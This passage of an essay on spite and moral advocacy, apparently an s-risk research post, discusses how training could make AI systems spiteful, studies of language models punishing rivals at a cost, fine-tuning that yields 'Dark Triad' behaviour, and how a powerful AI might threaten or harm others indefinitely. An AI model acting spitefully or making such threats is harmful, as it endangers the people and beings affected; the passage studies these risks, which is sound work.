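The attacker therefore has to choose its victims. Hamilton's version also implied that an animal in a small enough population could benefit from harming others at random, because it would be less related to each of them than to the population as a whole, including itself. Patel and colleagues show that this is selfishness, since the attacker or its offspring get part of the benefit of reduced competition. Gardner and West argue in *Spite and the scale of competition* that true spite does better when competition is local, because nearby kin then gain what the victims lose.

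*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples of spite in this strict sense extraordinarily rare, partly because researchers can seldom rule out that the attacker benefits later. AI systems don't have relatives, but the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could produce something similar if it made groups of related systems compete for scarce resources.

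### When a reputation for spite pays

Game theorists have a different explanation, in which spite benefits the spiteful agent because others know about it. They assume that selection acts on preferences and that agents behave rationally given their preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe a simple game of this sort. One case is equivalent to two firms that sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output, with no production costs. In this case, selection leads to firms that count a third of their rival's profit as their own loss.

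| | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms self-interested | 4 each | 16 each |
| Spiteful firm facing a self-interested one | 4.8 against 3.6 | 17.28 against 12.96 |
| Both firms spiteful | 4.5 each | 13.50 each |

The spiteful firm produces more because every extra unit also lowers its rival's price. The rival expects this and cuts back, which leaves the spiteful firm richer than if it had cared only about profit. Against a spiteful rival, a spiteful firm earns 13.50 and a self-interested one earns 12.96. So spite spreads, and both firms end up poorer than when they started.

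This depends on each firm knowing what the other wants. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) found that spiteful preferences were stable under a wide range of conditions, but that only selfish ones were stable when agents had incomplete information. DiGiovanni and colleagues found that spite is no longer the only stable outcome once firms can commit to a fixed output regardless of what their rivals prefer. In their simulations, spite returned when agents played many different games and were heavily penalised for keeping a separate rule for each. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) found that spite can also emerge because agents' behaviour and their choice of whom to deal with evolve together.

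None of this directly produces an agent that would hurt hens. The firms want their rivals to earn less, and torturing hens that a rival's owner is fond of wouldn't reduce the rival's profit. For moral circle expansion to matter, their preference would have to extend from what the rival has to everything the rival cares about. That might happen in an agent that learned to thwart its rivals in many kinds of contest, but the models don't show it.

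### Paying to destroy other people's money

Experiments with people have tested for spite more directly. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove every ordinary reason to harm someone. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost or benefit to themselves. In one version, the partner could see exactly how much they had destroyed. In the other, the partner also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, and so usually couldn't tell how much of the loss was deliberate.

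The students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions when their partner could see it and 39.4 percent when they could hide it. Those who saw their partner destroy money retaliated at once, and Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, not kindness, kept the rate low when partners could see. They acknowledged that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

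Since destruction was free, the experiment couldn't show that anyone would pay for it. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) charged players to destroy another player's money, and found that they destroyed significantly more when that player might lose it anyway. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants had 40 tokens and could spend up to 20, and each token they spent took five from somebody else. Spenders got nothing in return, so by the formula, spending was worthwhile only if s was above 0.2.

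*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. They destroyed others' earnings at about 30 percent of opportunities and took about 20 percent of the maximum. The rate was 34 percent in games like Abbink and Sadrieh's and 60 percent in vendetta games, where two players take turns paying to steal from each other. In the simpler destruction games, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay for it, and there was some evidence that they took more from outsiders.

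These rates don't measure pure spite, since some participants were probably envious, some wanted revenge, and the sums were small. Unfair treatment also seems to make people harm others who aren't responsible for it. In *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, Grosch and Rau (2020) paid a randomly chosen half of their workers by relative performance and gave the others nothing. The unpaid workers then destroyed more of innocent coworkers' money than the control groups did.

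People also differ in how spiteful they are. Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale* describes research by the psychologist David Marcus, who asked people how strongly they agreed that, for example, they might turn up their music to annoy a neighbour who had complained, even at the risk of a fine. Spitefulness was highest among people who scored high on psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of sympathy. That combination is worrying because sympathy for victims would otherwise hold a spiteful person back.

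### How AI systems might become spiteful

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways that training could make an AI spiteful. If developers keep whichever of the competing agents scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores, and it may come to want to lower them for its own sake. Spite could also be useful as a commitment, as it was for the firms, if other agents can tell that a system would accept large losses to hurt them. A system that learns from human behaviour might copy people who retaliate even when it does them no good.

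An agent might also learn a useful rule and apply it too widely. Suppose agents in training threaten such harsh punishment for cheating that nobody ever cheats. They never have to carry out the punishment, so they never learn that it is excessive. Developers could then deploy an agent with a very severe policy that they have never seen in action.

Some evidence comes from language models, mostly small or older ones. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how to divide points between themselves and a rival model. One menu offered 5 points for the chooser and 7 for the rival; 4 and 1; 2 and −2; or −1 and −6. Under the formula for spite, a model should choose the second option if its s is between about 0.17 and 0.67, and the last only if s is above 0.75. With this sort of menu, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised its rival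 even when they left it with fewer points, while Mistral Small 3.2 cooperated throughout. On another menu, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after seeing the opponent make an aggressive choice.

However, the researchers had told the models that they were in a scored evaluation and whether they were ahead or behind. A model trying to win would make many of the same choices as one acting out of spite. The researchers' measure of "self-first" behaviour is also confusing because it goes up when a model gives up points, so the models' choices are better evidence than that measure.

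*Outraged AI* by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how readily four models punish unfairness. A model watched one player divide 30 points with another and could give up some of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and the number of points they had to give up generally affected their decisions less than it affected people's. This is retribution for unfairness, not spite, but an agent that punishes tiny offences almost regardless of what it loses could be just as dangerous an enemy as a spiteful one.

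*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports something closer to unprovoked harm. Four agents could contribute to a common pot and then punish one another. Models that are small by current standards (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) tended to punish those who had contributed most. They did this from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for, so the paper attributes it to a reflex that targets the most conspicuous player. The pattern varied with model size and the wording of the instructions, which one would not expect of a settled preference.

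Other results suggest that models favour fairness. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits and seemed to dislike inequality more than people usually do, although changing the prompt or the model's internal activity altered these preferences. Developers or users could also make a model nastier. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that a little extra training on narrow material can produce behaviour resembling human narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The experiments give little reason to think that AI systems are spiteful by default, but they do suggest that systems could easily become so.

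### Spite makes threats more credible and conflicts harder to end

An agent that enjoys its rival's loss gains something by causing harm, so its net cost of carrying out a threat is k − s·c·H. In the first example this is 2 − 5 = −3, so S would rather carry out the threat than not. Threateners usually have trouble convincing the target that they would follow through, and a negative net cost removes that problem.

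It also makes S a bad extortionist. S would still prefer to inflict the harm after A gave in, so A has no reason to give in unless S can bind itself to stop. Milder spite is more useful for making threats. Suppose S loses 6 by inflicting the harm instead of 2. Its satisfaction of 5 no longer outweighs the loss, so it will leave the victims alone if A gives in. But if A refuses, S loses only 1 on balance by going ahead, and a slightly more fearsome reputation would make up for that.

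A spiteful agent would also make threats that are more likely to be refused. Without spite, an agent demanding 10 would make this threat only if the chance of refusal were below 62.5 percent. With spite, the limit is about 92 percent, counting S's pleasure in what A loses by conceding. Near those limits, the victims' expected suffering is about 62 units without spite and 92 with it. If A's concern rose from 0.5 to 0.7, S's satisfaction from harming the victims would be 7, enough for S to harm them whether or not A gave in.

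Spite also leaves less room for compromise. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, each would accept any share above $30 rather than fight. If each state counts every dollar its rival has as a 50-cent loss to itself, the least it will accept rises to about $43, and the range of possible deals shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each counts it as a full dollar's loss, the range shrinks to zero. Each state is no more likely to win and would lose just as much money by fighting, but it now sees its rival's losses as a benefit.

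Retaliation can reduce destruction or increase it. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, it kept destruction rare when students could see who was responsible, but vendetta games had the highest rate of destruction in the studies that Karakostas and colleagues pooled. A vengeful agent treats each act of retaliation as a new wrong, and it has more ways to strike back when its opponent cares about more things.

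### How likely powerful agents are to be strongly spiteful

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that a general desire to seriously harm others is rare among humans, but that the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. It also thinks hostility to other groups played a large part in historical genocides. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* points out that people often believe a rival's gain is their own loss. That belief may lead them to hurt the rival even when doing so also harms them. This is closer to mistaken self-interest than to spite, and better information might correct it.

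Rare traits can still matter if the people who have them get power. *What is malevolence?* argues that malevolent people are common enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to affect the long-term future. But its definition of malevolence includes failing to value others' well-being, so much of what it describes could be indifference rather than spite. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus is more concerned about fanatical regimes. He puts the chance that one will control a non-trivial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely at perhaps more than 1 percent. In a pilot survey, he found that 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence that someone would create a hell, and that hell would punish the supposed sinners, not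 innocent beings whom the sinners care about.

How much harm spite does in AI systems depends largely on how they come to power. Spite wastes resources, so an AI competing for power should do worse if it acts spitefully, unless its reputation for spite makes others back down. Once it is secure, competition no longer restrains it, and it could go on hurting a rival for as long as it liked. A spiteful tendency that made little difference during training might then do a great deal of damage.

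Strong, unprovoked spite therefore seems unlikely in any particular powerful agent, though the evidence is too thin to estimate how unlikely. Vengefulness and hatred of a particular group seem considerably more likely. A vengeful agent that cares about individual guilt might spare hens because they had done nothing wrong. One that mainly wants its enemy to suffer might harm hens because its enemy loves them, but it would first need a grievance.

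## How moral campaigns create opponents

A campaign to widen moral concern could give an agent a reason to seek revenge. Asking people to care about hens implies that they have been treating hens badly, and some will resent that. If the resentment grew into lasting hostility between powerful groups, campaigners would have helped to create both the opponents who could make the campaign backfire and their motive for doing harm.

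People can oppose a moral campaign, or dislike the campaigners, without being spiteful. Suppose campaigners want a town to ban battery cages. One resident thinks caged hens are well enough off and votes against the ban, which is ordinary disagreement. The local egg farmers pay for advertisements against it, which is organised opposition. Another resident can't stand the campaigners but votes for the ban. Someone else buys a hen and mistreats it to upset the campaigners, and only this person shows the spite that the argument requires. Disagreement and organised opposition can keep hens in cages, but those hens suffer as a side effect of producing cheap eggs.

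### Resentment of people who seem to judge

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, usually about character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students also rated people's morality on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they rated vegetarians 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

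A second experiment, with 255 meat-eating students, tested whether feeling judged causes the dislike. Some students imagined how vegetarians would rate the students' morality before rating vegetarians on ten traits, while the others rated vegetarians first. Those who imagined being judged first rated vegetarians more harshly, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation.

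The harsher group also defended meat-eating slightly less, scoring 4.92 against 5.15. The difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation, could be due to chance, although it became clearer once Minson and Monin adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians. They suggest that students who had already disparaged vegetarians felt less need to defend meat-eating. If so, disliking campaigners can partly replace opposing their cause.

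Later work found similar resentment in other settings. Leach and Dhont, in *Non-speciesist language conveys moral commitments to animals and evokes do-gooder derogation*, report that non-speciesist wording alone can provoke it. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, found that people thought less of a vegan who spoke of duties than of one who spoke of consequences, and expected more reproach from the former. *Veg\*ns and omnivores reciprocal attitudes and dehumanization* (Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza, 2022) describes a 2017 study in which meat-eaters viewed vegetarians and vegans at least as negatively as they viewed several groups that often suffer prejudice.

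Such feelings sometimes lead to action. A researcher told RNZ (2019) that people in the United Kingdom were increasingly harassing vegans and in some cases assaulting them. SBS reports that in 2017, residents in Aargau, Switzerland, called on the authorities to refuse citizenship to a vegan who had criticised hunting, piglet racing and cowbells. They found her annoying and wanted to keep her from becoming Swiss, but they did not propose treating the animals worse.

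### What protest does to support for the cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. They saw the protesters as immoral, felt less connected to them and identified less with the movement.

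Protests against meat may create opponents even when they are peaceful. *The vegan dilemma* reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 449 Australian and British participants read about vegan protests, some of which blocked traffic. Disruption worsened attitudes towards vegans only among women. In the second, 934 Australian students read about either a vegan protest or one against fast fashion. Those who read about the vegan protest thought worse of vegans and more readily defended meat as natural, necessary and normal. Whether the protest was disruptive made no difference to the main result.

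The second result is hard to interpret because the comparison article was about fast fashion. An article about clothes gives readers no reason to defend eating meat, so any reminder of the case for veganism, rather than the protest itself, may have caused the effect. The researchers also used real news articles, so they could not control every difference between the stories, as Faunalytics' *Do Disruptive Protests Help Vegan Advocacy?* points out.

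Evidence from climate protests is mixed. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which Jarren Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. Participants in both countries showed less support for the activists who damaged the building. But in the British sample, where the researchers asked more detailed questions, the extreme protest increased concern about climate change and intentions to act on it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* instead reports that such tactics turned people against climate policies as well as the movement.

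Surveys taken during real protests can be used to check these experiments. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports no sign that support for climate policies fell. One reader objected that a few days was too soon to see a backlash. The researchers replied that at least some of it should have been visible at the height of the disruption. Their reply is reasonable, but neither the surveys nor the experiments would detect opposition that takes years to organise.

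Radical protesters may also make other campaigners look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by contrast. Feinberg and Willer had found that radical tactics reduced support for the movement as a whole. Both findings can be true if people support the radicals less and the moderates more. In one of two later experiments on environmental groups, radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but in the other they only reduced support for the radicals.

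The sociologist Herbert Haines found that white groups donated more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP as more radical organisations appeared during the American civil rights movement. He saw no white backlash in the funding. But donations are only one kind of reaction, and other white people may have become more hostile even as these donors gave more.

The evidence that extreme protesters make themselves disliked is fairly solid, but whether studies find that they damage their cause depends on the cause and on how researchers measure support. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* finds strong evidence that nonviolent protests work better than violent ones, but not enough evidence that protests reliably improve public opinion in the long term. Participants who support animal rights less after reading an article have moved towards disagreement, but none of these experiments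 gave them an opportunity to hurt animals, so the results can't show whether anyone wanted to.

### Campaigners who persuade themselves

Groups can also move apart because campaigners' own views become stronger. In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues (2020) tested for self-persuasion, in which people talk themselves into a stronger version of what they already believe. They asked 588 people to argue for their own position on migration or climate policy, and randomly assigned them to use either moral arguments or practical ones, such as economic costs and benefits.

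The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the experiment designed to test polarisation, 218 Australian students argued about a policy that would limit winter heating to 20°C. Those told to argue morally did not become significantly more extreme than those told to argue practically (p = 0.16). Abeywickrama and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in that students told to argue morally used more moral language, and those who used more of it became slightly more extreme. But when they repeated the task with 115 Americans discussing migration, moral language did not predict polarisation.

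That last experiment did find that people making moral arguments were more eager to persuade others and more confident of succeeding, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). Across the two experiments combined, polarisation was most clearly linked to language about loyalty, authority and purity, though the correlation was only 0.12. For language about harm and fairness, which animal campaigners mostly use, the estimate was 0.09, and the true correlation could be zero.

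So moral campaigning may make campaigners somewhat more zealous, and their zeal could provoke the people they try to convert. But the experiment didn't follow those people, and it doesn't show that anyone came to dislike the other side.

### Whether a wider moral circle has organised enemies

In 2017 Baumann was optimistic that smart efforts to spread compassion would not provoke much opposition. Baumann thought they were less likely to backfire than the Westboro Baptist Church's campaign against gay people, which may have created more activists for gay rights. People who disagreed with compassionate ideas didn't see them as a serious harm to their own values, Baumann argued, and there was "no anti-antispeciesism movement" (antispeciesism is the view that a being's species is no reason to discount its suffering). Baumann also thought that altruistic values almost never have exact opposites,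 since nobody wants to minimise total welfare.

Farm industries have organised against animal campaigners. From 2012, several American states passed what critics call ag-gag laws to stop activists from filming undercover on farms. Idaho passed one in 2014 after the charity Mercy For Animals published a video of workers beating dairy cows, and the state's dairy association helped write it. Advocacy clearly provoked this law, because without undercover filming there would have been nothing to ban. The dairies also had an economic interest in keeping cameras out.

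Opposition also has an ideological side. In *What can vegans learn from anti-vegans?*, Gregson, Piazza and Boyd study people who publicly oppose veganism in their own Reddit communities. These communities come closer to a movement against antispeciesism, though a person can join to argue about nutrition or mock vegans without having any view on how much a cow's suffering matters.

The clearest test since 2017 is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering the animal. Anthis counted the Good Food Institute's support for such products among the achievements of animal advocacy. Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in late 2023. In May 2024, Florida became the first American state to ban its sale, and Alabama followed within days. Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas passed permanent or temporary bans in 2025.

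Economic interest explains much of this, but not all. Italy's largest farmers' association, Coldiretti, collected signatures for a ban. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented his state's ban as protection for its ranchers, and Florida's agriculture commissioner was an egg farmer. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, owns one of the country's largest pork businesses. Yet the Meat Institute, which represents big American meat packers, opposed state bans, and Tyson and Cargill had both invested in cultivated meat. Cultivated meat was also hardly on sale anywhere, so it was taking almost no business from ranchers.

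Cultural fears explain some of the opposition to cultivated meat. DeSantis said that Florida was resisting a global elite that wanted to make people eat laboratory meat and insects. Italy's government cited public health and the country's culinary heritage. These complaints are more about climate policy, distant authority and tradition than about animal campaigners. Even if companies had developed cultivated meat purely for profit, without any campaigners, ranchers and cultural conservatives would have had most of the same reasons to ban it.

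The bans are therefore organised opposition that advocacy contributed to, though probably only in a minor way. They could lead to a lot of animal suffering by delaying a substitute for farming. But the legislators wanted to protect farmers and a way of life, and would presumably have supported the bans just as much if cows could not suffer. Baumann was wrong if the claim was that concern for animals would meet little organised resistance. The evidence fits much better with the narrower claim that hardly anyone fights for the exact opposite of compassion.

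### Laws and opinions on the moral status of AI

Lawmakers have also begun to specify what cannot be a legal person. In 2022 Idaho ruled out personhood for environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, with a list that included bodies of water, plants and weather. These laws make it harder for courts to turn moral concern for animals or AI systems into legal rights.

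The Idaho law passed before ChatGPT was released, when very few people were campaigning for AI systems, so those campaigners are very unlikely to have provoked it. Campaigns for nature and animals are a better explanation. Environmentalists had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, and the Nonhuman Rights Project had been suing since 2013 for courts to recognise chimpanzees and elephants as persons. Landowners and farmers had economic reasons to worry about such rights. Legislators seem to have included AI because they were ruling out new kinds of legal person in general, so a backlash against concern for one kind of being can exclude others whose advocates have barely started.

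A bill that Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Claggett's main explanation was that humans should remain liable for what their systems do. Someone who thought AI systems could suffer might share that worry, since a company could try to blame its own misconduct on its product. But assigning liability doesn't require declaring the systems nonsentient, and the declaration would fix in law an answer that later evidence might contradict.

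Public opinion on AI looks divided, with little sign of hatred. In the Sentience Institute's survey of American adults, published in 2025, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. The figures come from 2023, when far fewer people used AI systems. People could support a ban because they fear AI, fear mistreating it, or both, so the 69 percent shouldn't be counted as opponents of moral concern for AI.

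In another survey, conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. In both groups, more people supported welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Respondents disagreed about whether anyone should create such systems and what rights they should have. Hardly any campaign had reached these people, so their answers are evidence of pre-existing disagreement, not of backlash.

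These results bear on Anthis's 2018 claim that "very few people seem to have small moral circles as a deeply-held value". When Anthis raised moral circle expansion in conversation, nobody replied, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" Anthis thought a small circle was usually a casual attitude that people were willing or even happy to change, unlike their religion or their concern for close family.

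Some people now defend narrower concern on principle. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *When development constricts our moral circle* that philosophical arguments for expansion have sparked a reaction in favour of "moral narrowness" and *ordo amoris*, a Christian idea of the right order of love. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, brought the phrase to a large audience in January 2025 when he argued that people should put family, neighbours and fellow citizens before the rest of the world. Pope Francis rejected that reading in a letter to American bishops the following month.

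Even so, people can rank some above others without excluding anyone. Somebody who puts their children first can still object to torturing strangers, and Vance was talking about migrants and foreigners, not animals. Marshall and colleagues also review evidence that young children often think people must help strangers as well as family and friends, and that this view narrows with age in Germany and the United States. So at least some of the narrowness seems to be learned, although people can hold learned values deeply.

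Anthis acknowledged that a small moral circle is often connected to deeper values, and this connection explains most of the later conflict. Many people are devoted to ranching, national cuisine or the special standing of human beings, even if few care much about the idea that cows don't matter. Anyone who asks them to care about cows or AI systems can seem to be attacking what they value. A conversation with a researcher also doesn't reliably predict how people will react when a law threatens their business.

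### Harming what campaigners care about

Some campaigns have led people to harm the animals they were meant to protect, but the cases that are easy to find are small. In 2003 the animal rights organisation PETA toured an exhibition that compared factory farms to Nazi death camps. The blogger Meryl Yourish responded by proposing a day on which people would eat an animal for PETA. In 2019 two men ate raw squirrels in front of a vegan food stall in London, and a court later fined them for disorderly behaviour.

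Meat was chosen as the insult because PETA cares about animals, so the proposed day has the structure of spite. It is less clear how much additional harm followed. Participants who would have eaten steak anyway did no extra harm to cattle. The squirrels were already dead, and the two men described their stunt as a protest against veganism. Both protests were also jokes or performances that took little effort and attracted attention.

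Ordinary sympathy is probably one reason such cases are rare and mild. In the model of spite, a little sympathy for the victims can outweigh weak spite. Most meat-eaters feel some sympathy for an animal in pain, even if they pay for farming that causes it. They would have to dislike vegans a great deal to want to hurt an animal to spite them.

Milder reactions to a campaign could still weaken this protection. Suppose two groups would each give up 0.1 to prevent one unit of animal suffering, and a campaign raises this to 0.5 in one group only. If the strength of the other group's spite, s, is 0.15, that group gains 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 of spiteful satisfaction from a unit of suffering but loses 0.1 through sympathy, so it leaves the animals alone. If the campaign also lowers that group's concern for animals to 0.05, the satisfaction exceeds the loss, and harming animals becomes worthwhile if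 it takes few enough resources. The same happens if the group's concern stays at 0.1 but dislike of the campaigners pushes s above 0.2.

These figures are invented, and dislike may not turn into spite in this way at all. The students in Minson and Monin's experiment found vegetarians annoying but still rated them as slightly more moral than meat-eaters. An experiment could test the link by having an animal campaigner criticise people, then comparing how much they pay to cancel a donation to an animal shelter with how much they pay to cancel a donation the campaigner does not care about. If they paid more to cancel the shelter donation, they would be showing the spite that the argument assumes.

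### Polarisation as a risk factor

A campaign could also make s-risks more likely without making anyone spiteful straight away. In an essay on risk factors for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann lists polarisation together with divergence of values, meaning that powerful actors have values with little in common or in direct conflict. Groups with very different values can still tolerate each other, for instance because they aren't certain that their own morality is right. The danger is greatest when they also have no understanding of one another's views.

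Besides escalation and hatred, Baumann gives two reasons that don't involve anyone wanting to cause harm. A powerful faction may override other people's moral concerns, including their efforts to prevent s-risks. Polarised factions also find it hard to compromise, so they may miss easy ways of reducing suffering that each would have accepted as part of a deal. Baumann compares these to stunning animals before slaughter, which prevents a lot of suffering in societies that care fairly little about farm animals.

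This gives advocates a reason to worry about being disliked even if nobody ever harms animals out of spite. A campaign might double the number of people who care deeply about digital minds while convincing everyone else that any protection for digital minds is a victory for their opponents. If that unconvinced majority would otherwise have agreed to safeguards that required little of them, the campaign could leave digital minds worse off despite the added support. Campaigners can often choose methods that provoke less hostility, and a campaign that persuaded both sides would bring their values closer together.

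The harm from polarisation depends on what else goes wrong. Baumann lists polarisation as one of four risk factors, along with advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks and weak law enforcement, and guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one. Institutions that enforce a fair compromise can make up for a widespread lack of compassion. Hostility towards vegans today exists in societies that have working courts and cannot create digital victims. The same hostility would be more dangerous between powers that could create such victims and were not bound by shared laws.

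## Which future agents could be affected by advocacy today

People who dislike vegans today cannot torture simulated animals on a distant planet. A campaign today could contribute to that kind of harm only if its effects last until some agents can inflict it. Those effects could be a wider moral circle among the agents being threatened or spited, a grudge among those who would inflict the harm, or both.

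A future agent with any history can threaten a target over something the target cares about, as long as the target's concern lasts and the agent finds out about it. The same is true of an agent whose spite has some other cause, such as competition during training. Spite caused by the campaign itself also requires resentment to last in one group while concern lasts in another. Suppose, for illustration, that the concern has a 30 percent chance of lasting long enough and the resentment has a 10 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both last is 3 percent. A feud could keep both alive, with each side teaching its children what the other stands for, but the chance that both last still can't exceed the 10 percent chance that the resentment does.

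### Human factions and their descendants

Advocacy can change both the target and the adversary when both descend from people who encountered the campaign. Grudges can last for centuries when leaders find them useful. In 1989 Slobodan Milošević addressed a huge crowd of Serbs on the 600th anniversary of the Battle of Kosovo. But France and Germany signed a treaty of friendship in 1963, after fighting three wars between 1870 and 1945. Annoyance at vegetarians is far milder than either hatred, and by itself it would probably fade within a few generations. It is more likely to last as part of a bigger division, such as one between political parties or religions. People who inherit that division might then hurt digital animals because the other side loves them, even if they have never heard of the campaign that made the subject divisive.

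### Whether changes in values last

Concern for animals could fade too. Baumann's 2017 essay on moral advocacy considers the possibility that values, like an ecosystem, return to an equilibrium because each campaign provokes a backlash. Alternatively, technology may drive values. For example, slavery may have ended because industrialisation made slaves unnecessary, not because abolitionists won the argument. If either view is right, today's campaigns may do little good or harm in the far future.

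Baumann thought these doubts were reasonable but not decisive. Democracy, feminism and anti-racism spread at least partly through advocacy, and societies have not simply returned to their earlier values. Values also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up the development of cultivated meat. Even if values evolve chaotically, a campaign's effect could grow over time, since converts may recruit others. A campaign whose effects eventually fade could still matter if its recruits helped shape advanced AI first.

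The historical examples show that values can change greatly, but they cover a few centuries at most. Each movement also grew alongside large economic changes, so we can't tell from its success how much advocacy contributed.

A return to equilibrium might still leave animals at greater risk from spite. Suppose everyone in a society would give up 0.1 to prevent a unit of animal suffering. A campaign raises this to 0.5 for a tenth of the population, and the backlash lowers it to about 0.056 for everyone else. The average is back at 0.1, so a survey of average concern would show no lasting change. But because concern is now uneven, much milder spite is enough to make hurting the animals worthwhile for the majority. In the model of spite, s had to be above 1 before the campaign, but afterwards it only has to be above about 0.11.

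In 2018, Anthis doubted that moral progress makes a later reversal more likely. An equilibrium matters only while values can still drift, and Anthis described three ways the drift could stop. Designers could fix an AI's values, or at least shield them from other people's opinions. Ships carrying settlers could travel too fast for later moral views to reach them. Or civilisation could become so large and varied that the ways societies now change their values would no longer work.

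Anthis saw these as reasons to expand the moral circle soon, but they could also make uneven expansion permanent. If one ship left before its society started to care about digital minds and another left a century later, distance could preserve the difference in their values indefinitely. An AI in charge of everything would instead preserve a single moral circle and leave no rivals except any from outside.

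Timing matters most for resentment. A backlash that would fade in 50 years does no lasting harm if lock-in is 200 years away, but it could become permanent if lock-in comes in 10. Advocates who hurry because they expect lock-in soon therefore have the least time to undo any hostility they cause.

### What language models have absorbed about animals

AI systems could preserve human values more faithfully than human descendants do. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers then train them further to behave in particular ways. Advocacy could influence both the writing and the further training, and the resulting system could be either a target of threats and spite or a source of them.

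In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that discounted animals' interests, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86 percent as speciesist but labelled only 34 percent morally wrong. They labelled statements about using animals for fur morally wrong more often (49 percent) than statements about using them for meat (28 percent), a pattern similar to attitudes in Western societies. Newer or more capable models were not consistently more critical.

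Other tests gave more mixed results. Jotautaitė and colleagues compared seven models with people, and six of the models expressed considerably less speciesist attitudes on a standard questionnaire. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, which most people do less consistently. The models showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, whereas people favoured the human. The models may therefore give more weight to mental abilities than to species, although the wording of that test drew attention to those abilities.

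Models may also fail to act on the concern they express. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19 percent. The researchers made the exploitative outing the closest match to each request, so low scores partly reflect the models giving customers what they asked for. Nobody has run the same test on human travel agents.

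When the instructions instead described the travel company as caring about people, animals and places, the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often. An AI's concern for animals may therefore depend heavily on whom it works for. A threatener would have to find out what the system would give up in its actual job, which none of these tests measured.

The travel experiment also suggests that campaigners might influence models through public writing, without meeting a developer. Across its 13 scenarios, models were more likely to avoid an activity when animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of welfare discussion was a weaker predictor, and its correlation could be due to chance. Marine parks attract plenty of criticism but even more ordinary tourist writing, and the models booked an Orlando park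 almost every time. Brazilek and colleagues could not inspect the training data, and 13 scenarios is a small sample. If the link is real, advocates could have an unusually large influence on what models learn about beings that hardly anyone else writes about, such as simulated animals.

### How easily training changes a model's concern

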